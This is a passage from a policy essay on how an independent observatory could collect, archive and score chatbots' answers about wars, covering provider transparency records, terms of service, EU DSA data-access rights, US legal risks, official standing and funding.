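An archive should send copies to an outside institution within days. Google's promise to keep its old ads online lasted only weeks, and a law that requires a company to keep its own archive wouldn't help if the company went bankrupt. The TTPA repository is better designed in this respect because the Commission will run it. A chatbot archive about wars would need copies outside government as well, since the governments involved might want some answers removed.

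The observatory must also keep collecting answers itself. Before Facebook disabled the NYU accounts, it offered the researchers a set of its own targeting data as an alternative to the extension. An AI company could likewise cite its official log as a reason to block independent tests, which would remove the only way to check the log.

### What a provider could publish

A company can record things about its chatbot that no outsider can see. Some of these records would be easier to check than others:

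| Record | What it would add | How outsiders could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Change log | Dates of changes to the model, system prompt, filters and search | Compare the dates with sudden changes in the answers |
| System prompt | The exact wording in use on each day | Only partly, by looking for behaviour that contradicts them |
| Answers to a standard panel | The true model version, the pages retrieved and any filter that intervened | Ask the same questions in the app |
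| Refusal counts | How often real users got a refusal, by subject and language | Only with access to the company's logs |

The change log would probably help most. A dated entry could have settled whether Anthropic changed what it served as Claude Sonnet 5 for a few days in September 2026, which Vasilyev could only infer. Companies often test a change on a small share of users first, so the rules would need to set a minimum number of users a change must reach before it is logged. If an observatory repeatedly found large changes with no entry, it would have good reason to question whether the log was complete.

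Anthropic already publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025, after an unauthorised change made the chatbot bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Published prompts are useful but can't replace a change log, because Claude Opus 5's judgments shifted in September 2026 without any change to its published prompt.

Answers to a standard panel would have a further advantage if companies kept their old models, because they could run new questions on those models later. Suppose a court established in 2028 which officer had ordered an attack in 2026. A company could then run questions about that officer on its 2026 model to see what answers users would have received, even if nobody had thought to ask at the time. It couldn't recreate the web search results from 2026 unless it had saved them too.

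The weakness is that the company would know in advance which answers the public would see. It could run the panel with more computing power than ordinary users get, or improve its answers to only those questions. An observatory could check for this by asking the same questions in the app, with the same language, location and account type. With 100 questions, 20 answers to each from both the panel and the app, and the same variance assumptions as before, the difference between the two average scores would have a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the company's published answers scored three points higher, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

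Refusal counts are the hardest to verify, although companies could add them to reports they already produce. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* covers a full calendar year and includes standardised tables, as the DSA requires. Another table could give the share of questions about a particular war that ChatGPT declined to answer in each EU language. To protect users, it would have to omit groups with only a few conversations. Outsiders couldn't recalculate the figures, so an auditor with access to the underlying logs would have to check how OpenAI counted refusals.

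## Getting access without losing independence

An observatory needs regular access to products made by the companies it judges. It can use them as an ordinary customer, accept a company's help, negotiate a contract or rely on a legal right. Each route gives the company a different kind of leverage.

| Route | What the observatory gets | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts | The apps as users see them | Close the accounts for breaking its terms |
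| Paid API | The models, with automation allowed | Change the prices, limits or terms |
| Credits and research programmes | The same models, free or cheaper | Decline to renew after a critical report |
| Negotiated agreement | Extras such as notice of model changes | Bargain over publication, or walk away |
| Legal right | The data the law specifies | Dispute the request and delay |

### What the terms of service allow

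OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* apply to people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. They ban "Automatically or programmatically extracting data or Output", where "Output" means the chatbot's answers. On its face, this rules out using software like AI Forensics' browser system on ChatGPT. The clause doesn't stop people from typing questions and copying the answers by hand, as NewsGuard did for NPR. But at two minutes each, collecting the 25,000 weekly answers proposed earlier would take more than 800 hours a week, the work of about 20 full-time staff.

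Other clauses affect the designs described in earlier sections. Users must register with accurate information and may not share an account, so an observatory that wants new accounts the company won't recognise has to recruit real people to open them. Nobody may use the service in a country or territory under a US embargo. The United States has long embargoed Iran and Crimea, so staff can't collect ChatGPT's answers from a local address in either. They can ask in Persian from elsewhere, as long as they report where they asked.

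These rules may apply even to logged-out users, because under the terms people enter a contract by accepting them or simply by using the service.

The terms are less restrictive about publication. Users own the answers they receive, and nothing in the main text bans publishing test results. The contract also includes a separate policy on sharing and publication, and in earlier versions of it OpenAI welcomed research on its models' weaknesses. Some software companies have been much stricter. Oracle's database licences became notorious for barring customers from publishing performance tests without permission, a restriction known as a DeWitt clause after the computer scientist whose tests had annoyed the company.

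Publishing still carries a financial risk. OpenAI's terms require organisations to cover its costs, as far as the law permits, if a third party makes a claim arising from their use of the service or its answers. If an observatory published an answer that falsely accused a living person of a war crime, and that person sued OpenAI, the company could try to recover its costs from the observatory. The clause is in a section on business use, and it isn't clear whether that includes testing by a non-profit.

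The most worrying clause for independence in OpenAI's terms lets the company enforce a rule later even if it has delayed doing so. OpenAI could tolerate an observatory's automated collection for two years, then close its accounts the week after a damaging report. OpenAI does promise to act "reasonably and objectively" when it suspends an account, and users can appeal. But if the observatory had really breached the terms, OpenAI could give that as the reason without mentioning the report.

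Other companies have had similar rules. In 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms barred bots and scripts unless the user had an API key, and Google's general terms barred automated access that ignored a site's machine-readable instructions. X, where Grok answers many users in public posts, has banned scraping without written consent since 2023. In 2024 it added damages of $15,000 for every million posts someone collects in a day, though an observatory would collect far fewer. Terms change often, so staff should save a copy of each company's terms with every round.

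### The API, credits and research programmes

OpenAI allows automated collection through its API. Its *Business Terms* let customers extract data only "as permitted through the APIs", which covers a program that sends questions and stores the replies. Customers may also use the answers to build software that classifies text, but they may not distribute that software. If an observatory trained its own refusal detector on ChatGPT's answers, it might be unable to publish the detector, and outsiders couldn't fully check its scores. Publishing a list of refusal phrases instead, as AI Watchman does, avoids this problem.

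Some companies give researchers free API credits. Cen and colleagues covered about a quarter of their study's costs with credits from OpenAI and Google. They published their dataset, so readers can check whether the study favored the two companies.

Credits also make some companies' chatbots cheaper to test than others. A team short of money might ask the more expensive chatbots fewer questions, which would make the results for those chatbots less precise. An observatory should set the same number of questions for every chatbot before it asks anyone for credits.

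Formal research programmes tend to be small. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in credits per project. At the earlier estimate of 4 cents an answer, the full amount would pay for 25,000 answers, enough to run the proposed panel on one chatbot for five weeks. Applicants also have to describe their project first, which lets the company choose what it subsidises.

Credits also pay for API answers, not the ones the public sees in the app. Stanusch and colleagues say that researchers rarely get access to the chatbots themselves, and that large tests therefore need costly independent collection software.

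For a weekly observatory, credits are probably not worth the risk. The whole API bill came to about $50,000 a year in the earlier estimate, or $10,000 per chatbot. An observatory that can pay its staff can usually cover that too, and then it doesn't depend on credits a company could withdraw. If the observatory does accept credits, it should publish the amounts and keep enough in reserve to replace them for a year.

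### ChatGPT's new duties in the EU

Buying access gives an observatory only what any customer gets. In the EU, an observatory may soon get more, because the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it combines conversation with web search. According to *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May, ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to come under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA).

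ChatGPT's search function had passed the threshold of 45 million monthly EU users long before the designation. Euronews reported OpenAI's figure of 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025. By the time of the designation, the figure was 159.1 million, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page now lists 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026, up 54% in a year. All three figures count only people who used search, so ChatGPT's total audience is larger.

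*ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) lists the duties that begin in January 2027, including assessing the risks the service creates, undergoing a yearly audit and opening internal data to approved researchers. The audits are a poor substitute for an observatory because OpenAI will choose and pay its own auditor. Access to data looks more useful, but in November 2026 OpenAI's page gave contact details only for authorities, users and people reporting illegal content, not for researchers.

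#### Public data and internal data

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to data. One of them, Article 40(12), covers data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface. Researchers at universities and non-profit organisations can use it without a regulator's prior approval. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data, and their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections, public debate or public security.

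This wording suits a social network, where a public post exists whether or not a researcher looks at it. A ChatGPT answer exists only after someone asks for it, and only that person can see it. OpenAI could argue that such an answer isn't public. Researchers could reply that anyone can ask ChatGPT the same question, so its answers are as public as search results. The researchers' reading makes more sense for a search engine, whose results also appear only in response to a query, but regulators or courts will have to settle the point.

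If the second reading prevails, OpenAI's ban on automated collection may not be enforceable against qualified researchers. The Commission fined X partly because X's terms barred such researchers from scraping public data, but X's appeal could still overturn that decision.

Article 40(4) covers internal data, such as the logs an observatory would need to check a company's refusal counts. An act the Commission adopted in 2025 sets out the procedure, which works as follows:

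1. Researchers apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, show why they need the data and promise to publish their results free of charge.
2. The regulator in the company's home country decides. For ChatGPT, this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
3. The regulator sends the company a request. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would endanger security or confidential information.
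4. The researchers receive the data under conditions that protect it, which may mean working inside a secure system.

This route helps preserve independence mainly because a regulator, not OpenAI, decides who qualifies. The German non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using it to study a similar product, Vermeulen and Lemoine report. It is investigating whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

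An observatory could ask OpenAI when it changed its filters, or how often ChatGPT searches the web when people ask about a war. But the procedure takes months and each request needs its own justification, so these requests would supplement weekly collection, not replace it. Slaughter and May also note that trade secrets limit what researchers can get, and OpenAI might well claim that its routing rules are trade secrets. Because the research has to concern risks in the EU, a request about the war in Ukraine would be easier to justify than one about Kashmir.

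These rights would also cover only some of the chatbots in the panel. Google Search and Bing are designated search engines, so their AI features may fall under the same rules, but the Claude app had not itself been designated when the Commission announced ChatGPT's designation. An observatory could therefore learn why ChatGPT's answers changed but have to guess why Claude's did.

#### Answers given without a search

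It is still unclear whether the new duties cover everything ChatGPT says. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, relays a Politico report that ordinary conversation may fall outside them. The rules should apply when a user asks who is standing in a local election, but may not if the user goes on to discuss whom to vote for.

Vermeulen and Lemoine see a way to include chat. The designation doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and the law requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems", which they argue could include the chat function. The European Commission says it can now investigate "any related system" where applicable, but it hasn't said that chat is one. According to MLex, a cross-party group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether search and chat are one service or two, and whether treating them as two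 would leave gaps.

*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues for classifying ChatGPT as both a search engine and a platform. Stan sees a drawback in the platform label, because the law protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Calling a chatbot a platform could imply that its answers are someone else's content.

The narrow reading would leave a serious gap for an observatory. ChatGPT's denial of the raid on Caracas, for example, probably came from a failure to search. If so, the narrow reading would apply the DSA to the correct answer ChatGPT gave two days later but not to the false one. OpenAI could also shrink its legal duties by having ChatGPT search less often. A sensible rule would cover any question that a search could have helped answer, whether or not ChatGPT ran one.

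### Legal risk in the United States

American researchers have no equivalent of Article 40, so their main concern is whether a company can punish them for testing its product. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and for years researchers feared that breaking a website's terms might count.

In *Sandvig v. Barr*, academics wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fictitious job seekers and employers, which the sites' terms prohibited. A federal court in Washington ruled in 2020 that breaking a site's terms isn't by itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It then dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution under that law. The following year, the Supreme Court also read the act narrowly, in a case about a police officer who had misused a database.

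A researcher can still get into legal trouble by continuing after a company objects. In 2016, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held Power Ventures liable under the act because it kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook told it in a letter to stop. An observatory that gets such a letter should pause automated collection and call a lawyer. In the meantime, it can type questions by hand only if the letter doesn't withdraw the observatory's permission to use the service altogether.

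Contract law is a more likely threat to an observatory than computer-misuse law. The data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit in 2022 that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably didn't violate the computer-misuse law. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. Collecting answers without an account may be safer. In 2024, a California court decided that Meta's terms didn't prohibit the company Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out. But that decision depended on the wording of Meta's terms, and OpenAI's European terms are written to bind anyone who uses the service.

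The closest case to an observatory's situation is *X v. CCDH*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, had published reports on hate speech on X. In 2023, X sued it for scraping posts and for using a commercial data tool without permission, and sought millions of dollars for advertising it said it had lost. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. The losses X complained about came from what the reports said rather than how the group had collected the posts. X appealed.

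The court's reasoning would help an observatory whose collection does no measurable harm. A few thousand slow queries a week cost a chatbot company very little, so any loss would come mostly from publishing the results. But the ruling came from a trial court and doesn't bind other judges. The non-profit also had to pay lawyers long before it won, and a small university project might drop a true finding to avoid the same bill. An observatory should have legal insurance or a law firm's promise of free help before it publishes anything.

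### Promises not to punish researchers

A company can remove most of this risk by promising not to use its terms against good-faith researchers. Longpre and colleagues proposed such a promise in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), and several hundred people signed an open letter in support. They asked companies for a legal commitment not to sue people who test a product in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find, and a technical commitment not to suspend their accounts for the testing. To keep companies from favouring friendly researchers, they suggested that independent bodies such as universities could decide who qualifies, and that anyone who lost an account should get a reason and a chance to appeal.

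The technical promise matters to an observatory because some of its questions ask for propaganda. OpenAI's terms describe automated systems that look for violations, for which the company can suspend an account. A filter can't distinguish a researcher who requests a fake article about refugees from a propagandist who wants to post it. The observatory could therefore lose an account halfway through a round even if no one at the company had decided to obstruct it.

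Companies had adopted only part of the idea when Longpre and colleagues wrote. Several promised to protect people who looked for security flaws, such as a bug that exposes other users' chats. Those promises didn't clearly extend to someone who measures how a chatbot describes the annexation of Crimea, since a biased answer isn't a security flaw.

A safe harbour could also require the researcher to report problems to the company first and wait before publishing. This makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit. For a false answer about an air strike, a 90-day wait would let the company correct the answer without the public learning of the error during the weeks when it mattered. An observatory should agree to wait a few days at most for the company's comment.

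### What an agreement should say

Besides a safe harbour, a company might offer benefits such as permission to automate the app, higher limits and a private record of model changes. An observatory could accept these if the contract is public and protects its independence in the following ways.

The company gets no veto over publication. It can see a finding five working days early, point out errors and have its reply published with it. It can also ask the observatory to remove personal data or details that would help an attacker. If they disagree, an outside arbitrator decides. The contract should also rule out indirect vetoes, such as a ban on "disparaging" the company or a right to approve how the observatory describes the product.

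The company should give the observatory a week's notice of changes to the model, system prompt, filters and search. Under its consumer terms, OpenAI promises 30 days' notice only of changes that seriously disadvantage the user, and a new filter on questions about Israel might not qualify. With a week's notice, the observatory could run an extra round just before the change and another just after. Urgent fixes can't wait a week, so the company should send notice of those the same day. The people who score answers shouldn't see any of these notices, because they might start looking for a difference.

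The company should give the observatory's traffic no special treatment, but this is hard to guarantee. The company needs to know which accounts to exempt from its limits, and it could then give those accounts better answers. The contract should therefore also allow some undeclared accounts. A law firm could hold the list of these accounts and, if the company suspends one, confirm that it belongs to the observatory. Suppose the declared accounts ask 100 questions 20 times each over four weeks, and the undeclared accounts ask the same questions five times each. Under the variance assumptions used earlier, the difference between their average scores would have a standard error of about 2 points. A gap of more than 4 points would be a reason to suspect special treatment.

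The company should offer the same contract to any group that meets published conditions, including its critics, and give written reasons for any refusal. Otherwise it could sign with a single friendly observatory and dismiss everyone else's findings as unauthorised. The contract must also prevent the company from cancelling because it dislikes a result.

Finally, the observatory has to be able to continue its work if the company withdraws. The agreement should let the observatory keep and publish every answer it has collected, and should require the company to continue access for six months after giving notice so that the old and new methods of collection can overlap. It must not waive the observatory's right to buy ordinary accounts or to request data under Article 40. Facebook cut off the NYU researchers in a single day, so an observatory should keep a tested way of collecting answers without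 the company's help, even while relations are good.

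## What public standing an observatory could have

When an observatory reports that a chatbot gives false answers about a war, the company doesn't have to respond. Yandex and the maker of Grok, for example, didn't reply to NPR about its test. Giving an observatory an official role could require companies to respond, but it might also let a government influence what counts as a good answer about a war it is fighting.

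An observatory's standing could take five main forms:

| Form | Powers | Funding | Accountable to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private watchdog | Can publish, but can't compel anyone | Donations, grants or sales | Its board and the courts | Companies can ignore it |
| Vetted research body | Can request internal data from the largest services in the EU | Research grants | The regulator that vetted it | Companies owe it data, but no reply |
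| Contributor to EU risk assessments and audits | Can supply evidence to an official process | Grants or a levy on companies | A regulator | Slow, and limited to risks in the EU |
| Public statistical agency | Could compel companies to supply data, if the law allowed it | Taxes | Parliament | The government can cut its budget or dismiss its head |
| International mission | Has whatever access companies and states agree to | Several governments and foundations | Its member organisations | Can't enforce anything |

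NewsGuard is a private watchdog, and in practice AI Watchman is too, although universities run it. An observatory could also be a vetted research body and use the data rights in Article 40 of the DSA. Those rights would help it investigate a fault but don't require the company to fix it.

A government can punish a statistical agency for an unwelcome number, although such an agency looks the most secure on paper because many countries protect their statisticians by law. On 1 August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures. A federal agency that scored chatbots' answers about who bombed the school in Minab would be at least as exposed to political punishment.

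### The example of election observers

International election observers regularly report on governments that may dislike their findings. In 2005, organisations including the African Union, the European Commission and the Carter Center endorsed a Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation at the United Nations. Under the declaration, a mission may not take money from the government whose election it observes, and it should be ready to disclose its funders. Observers can point out problems to election officials but may not try to direct the process.

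An observatory could adopt similar rules. It would take no money from the companies it tests, name its funders, and report faults without telling companies what their chatbots should say.

Election observers depend on an invitation, and the host can restrict them. In 2021, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) called off its mission to Russia's parliamentary election because the authorities had limited the number of observers. An observatory can use a public chatbot app without an invitation, though the company that runs the app may close its accounts.

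Election observation missions can also contradict each other. In 2004, observers from a group of former Soviet republics approved the second round of Ukraine's presidential election, while the OSCE mission found serious faults. Ukraine's Supreme Court then annulled the result. Disputes between observatories would be harder to settle. Election observers judge governments by treaties in which states have promised genuine elections, but no treaty sets out what a chatbot should tell people about Crimea. An international observatory would first have to get its members to agree on standards.

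### How a finding could enter EU law

In the EU, findings about ChatGPT could become part of an official process when its new duties begin in January 2027. Suppose an observatory shows that ChatGPT repeats false claims about the war in Ukraine in 20% of its Polish answers. The DSA then provides four stages at which the finding could matter:

1. Under Article 34, OpenAI has to assess at least once a year the risks its service poses to civic discourse and public security, among other things.
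2. Under Article 35, it has to take reasonable and effective measures against those risks.
3. Under Article 37, an outside auditor checks its compliance every year. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, OpenAI has a month to explain how it will follow the recommendations or why it won't.
4. If the European Commission finds a breach, it can fine OpenAI up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

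These articles don't require OpenAI to mention the observatory. OpenAI could decide that the Polish answers don't amount to a systemic risk, and the auditor, whom it pays, could agree. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that Article 34 opens the whole design of ChatGPT to scrutiny, from its training data to the way it selects and ranks sources. Stanusch and colleagues note that the Commission's guidelines of April 2024 also name AI-generated content as a source of systemic risk. Those guidelines deal with elections, so applying them to answers about an air strike would take a further argument.

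The process is also slow. The first platforms under the DSA assessed their risks in August 2023, but most of those assessments became public only in November 2024. On the same timetable, OpenAI's assessment would become public in about April 2028.

The EU's AI Act offers another route, through a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models that the Commission published in July 2025. Metaxa and Engler point out that the code requires developers of large models to mitigate harmful manipulation, which could include manipulation of political answers. But the code defines this risk as a strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour. A chatbot that repeats a false story because it found a bad web page probably doesn't meet that definition.

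The code may be more useful for access. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise free access to some outside evaluators who study systemic risks. They also agree not to train on the evaluators' questions without permission and not to retaliate against evaluators for publishing. An observatory would still have to persuade the companies that its subject is a systemic risk.

#### A duty to reply

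Lawmakers could require a company to reply to a finding without requiring it to change its chatbot. Coroners in England and Wales have a similar power. If an inquest reveals a danger that could cause more deaths, the coroner reports it to whoever can act on it. The recipient has 56 days to say what it will do or why it will do nothing, but the coroner can't order it to make changes. In 2022, a London coroner sent such a report to Meta, Pinterest and other companies after the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen large amounts of self-harm material online.

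An AI company could likewise have 30 days to state publicly whether it accepts a finding and what it has changed. Readers would learn more from this than from a yearly risk assessment, and sooner.

Such a law might fail in the United States. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that California probably couldn't force X to report how it defines and handles categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because the law compelled the company to speak on controversial subjects. Metaxa and Engler also cite a review by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, which found state bills on election misinformation from chatbots but no enacted laws. For now, an American observatory would have to rely on voluntary replies.

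### The danger of an official referee

An official observatory could do harm even if its staff were honest. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American and British governments, relying heavily on secret intelligence, said that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. If chatbots and an official observatory in Washington had existed then, its staff might well have put this claim in the reference answer and marked down any chatbot that doubted it. Companies whose scores fell would have adjusted their products.

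In 2004, the US-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. If an observatory with official standing had been grading chatbots before then and had treated the stockpiles as fact, every major chatbot could have been repeating the error within weeks, without any official ordering it. The observatory would have reported that accuracy was improving. A private monitor could have made the same mistake, but companies could have ignored it more safely.

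Supporters of official standing can point to several safeguards. Published methods would probably have helped most in 2003, because readers could have seen that the reference answer depended on secret intelligence. The rule proposed earlier requires independent specialists to examine published evidence, so under it the statement would have remained a claim attributed to the two governments.

Plural governance would also have helped, because a board with members from countries that opposed the war might have insisted on adding that UN inspectors had found no stockpiles. A right of reply would have let a company defend the doubt in its chatbot's answer next to the low score. If the observatory had been barred from ordering changes, the company could have kept that answer.

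These safeguards reduce the pressure on companies but don't remove it. A company that sells to the government or fears its regulators will take notice of an official score, whatever the law says about orders. So the objection seems right about official verdicts on disputed facts.

That objection is much weaker against an official record, because a public body could save the answers and count the refusals without deciding who bombed a school. Several independent groups could then score the same archive under their own published rules. People outside the government should choose the questions, since that choice can also favour one side.

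### The pressure on NewsGuard

A monitor with no official role can still face government pressure. On 20 May 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. The FTC sought journalistic materials, methods and communications, and the identities of employees and rated organisations since 2018, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had earlier accused NewsGuard of leading advertising boycotts to censor conservative and independent media. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then petitioned the agency in January 2026 to cancel the demand.

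The FTC gave an antitrust reason for its demand. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson described an investigation into whether companies had colluded to withhold advertising from news outlets and other publishers. Such collusion would be a legitimate subject for the FTC. NewsGuard (2026) sued in February, calling the demand retaliation for its journalism and citing Ferguson's public remarks about the agency's "coercive power".

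The threat to NewsGuard's income came through its customers. In September 2025, the FTC approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on conditions that, according to NewsGuard, effectively stop Omnicom from using its services. In 2026, three other advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, agreed to a settlement with similar terms, which bars them from directing advertisers' money according to views about the accuracy of news reporting unless the advertiser explicitly asks. On 16 April, the FTC dropped its demand for NewsGuard's records, saying the settlement had made it unnecessary.

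A federal judge then refused to issue a preliminary injunction against the FTC because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and its lawyer argued the case on 6 October 2026, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges questioned the lawyer about what harm the company had suffered. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

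Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, had more success in court. It received an FTC demand after reporting that companies' ads had appeared next to antisemitic posts on X. A district court blocked the demand while the case continued, and in October 2025 the D.C. Circuit (2025) left that order in place. The FTC withdrew this demand in April 2026 as well, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker.

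The NewsGuard dispute concerns its ratings of news sites, not its tests of chatbots, but losing ratings customers would leave the company with less money for the tests. A court can protect a monitor's right to publish without restoring its sales. Even a failed lawsuit can do damage. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026) argues that a suit against disinformation researchers had already achieved "actual censorship" before its dismissal, though Techdirt is openly hostile to such suits.

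### The US order on neutral models

In July 2025, President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It covers language models that federal agencies buy, not the public apps. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), explains how to apply the order. Models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

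Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules and give staff a way to report answers that violate these principles. Vendors must supply basic documents about each model. An agency can also ask about system prompts, filters, bias test results, and any changes made to comply with foreign regulations. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

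The truthfulness principle would apply well to answers about the Minab strike, but an agency of the government accused of the strike would decide whether those answers were truthful. The memo doesn't provide for an independent panel or a public record of complaints, so an observatory couldn't see the complaints. But if a company changed its public app in response to a complaint, the observatory's archive could show when the answers changed.

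Agencies are still putting the order into effect. The Department of Energy set out its approach in May in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). In June, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, published a draft contract clause for comment in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The clause would require contractors to ensure that models are "developed and monitored" under the principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. The comment period ended on 3 August.

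A separate FTC proposal would apply to the apps the public uses. Under its draft policy statement, a company that distorts its AI system's outputs for undisclosed ideological aims could be deceiving consumers. The consultation closed on 31 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026), and the FTC doesn't seem to have published a final version.

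The FTC's draft statement has drawn criticism. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) agreed that consumers value accurate answers, but objected that AI models are already biased and that removing unlawful bias can improve them. *Comments of Free Press* (Jindia, Benavidez and Wood, 2026) argues that the FTC has no authority to dictate AI outputs. The International Center for Law & Economics says the First Amendment limits what the agency can do under the statement.

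If the policy takes effect, the FTC could cite an observatory's scores as evidence against a company. The observatory can't prevent this, but its full archive would let the company and the court check whether a low score reflects a hidden slant.

### China's question banks

China has gone furthest in giving tests of chatbot answers legal force. Its interim rules for generative AI, in effect since 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that, for example, incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment.

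A technical document from February 2024 explains how to test for compliance. The provider needs at least 2,000 test questions, plus two more sets of at least 500 each. The chatbot should refuse at least 95% of the questions in the first set and no more than 5% of those in the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a chatbot can't pass by refusing everything political. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

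Like an observatory, these tests use a fixed set of questions, a scoring rule and a refusal rate. But the state decides what counts as a good answer, and a provider that fails may be unable to offer its service. Such rules may explain why DeepSeek so often refused censored topics in AI Watchman's tests, although those tests can't show the cause. The Chinese system is a strong argument against letting any government set a minimum score for answers about contested events.

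Minimum scores can also backfire in a democracy. Suppose a law bans chatbots that give false answers to more than 10% of an observatory's questions. A chatbot that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and 20 falsely could comply by refusing half the questions at random. It would then give about 10 false answers, but only about 40 correct ones, half as many as before. Companies already have reason to optimise for a public index, and penalties would give them much more. Regulators should therefore treat a bad score as a reason to investigate, not as an offence in itself.

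### Who pays

Funders can threaten an observatory's independence as much as a government can. Metaxa and Engler want AI companies to make research cheaper, and foundations and universities to build shared monitoring infrastructure. They also want a future US administration to revive the National Science Foundation's social science directorate and fund monitoring through it. They compare this monitoring to long-running surveys in education and labour economics, which federal agencies have supported for decades.

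The comparison suits a project whose value grows with the length of its record. But federal support can end abruptly. In April 2025, the National Science Foundation cancelled grants for research on misinformation, some of them partway through. Foundations usually fund projects for a few years at a time, and their interests change.

A levy would make the companies pay without letting them choose the observatory. The EU already charges the largest platforms and search engines a yearly fee to cover the cost of supervising them, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income. Part of a similar fee could go to an observatory. But the money would pass through officials, so the observatory would depend on them instead of the companies.

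It is safer to combine several sources and let none of them provide more than a fifth of the budget. An observatory with a $1 million annual budget would then lose at most $200,000 a year if its largest funder left. A reserve equal to one year's budget could cover that gap for five years.

Companies can also gain influence through jobs and side contracts. An analyst who hopes to work for OpenAI next year may hesitate to publish a harsh report about ChatGPT. Under the DSA, auditors may not sell related services to a company in the 12 months before or after they audit it. An observatory could apply the same rule to its staff and bar senior employees, for a year after they leave, from joining any company they have tested.

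### Terms both sides could accept

People who want an official role for an observatory and people who fear an arbiter of truth could probably agree on these conditions:

- The observatory can't order a company to change an answer, and no law sets a minimum score.
- People independent of the tested companies and the warring governments choose the questions and score the answers.
- If the observatory's own government is a party to a war, partners in other countries do the scoring for that war.
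- The observatory publishes its scoring rules, reference answers, funders and corrections, along with the answers themselves.
- Companies can comment before publication, and their replies appear next to the findings.
- The director serves a fixed term, and only an independent board can dismiss the director, for misconduct.
- Anyone can rescore the public archive and publish different results.

If companies have to reply, it should be only to well-supported findings, such as a change that passes in two rounds the stricter significance test described earlier.

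The two sides would still disagree about whether regulators may use the scores. Supporters can argue that companies will ignore findings that have no legal consequences. Critics can answer that any legal use pressures companies to adopt the observatory's view of a war. Letting regulators use the recorded answers but not the scores would be a partial compromise, because they would have to make and defend their own judgment.

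Supporters and critics would also disagree about official scores for well-documented events such as the Bucha massacre. Supporters would say that a public body helps people who deny the massacre if it declines to call their denial false. Critics would point to Iraq and ask who decides when an event is well enough documented.

The hardest disagreement may be over who belongs on the board. Without Russian or Chinese members, an international observatory would look like a Western project to much of the world. But members chosen by those governments could block questions about Bucha or Taiwan. Independent scholars from Russia and China would not give their governments a veto, but Moscow and Beijing would probably not accept them as representatives. Scholars who still live there could also be punished for their work.
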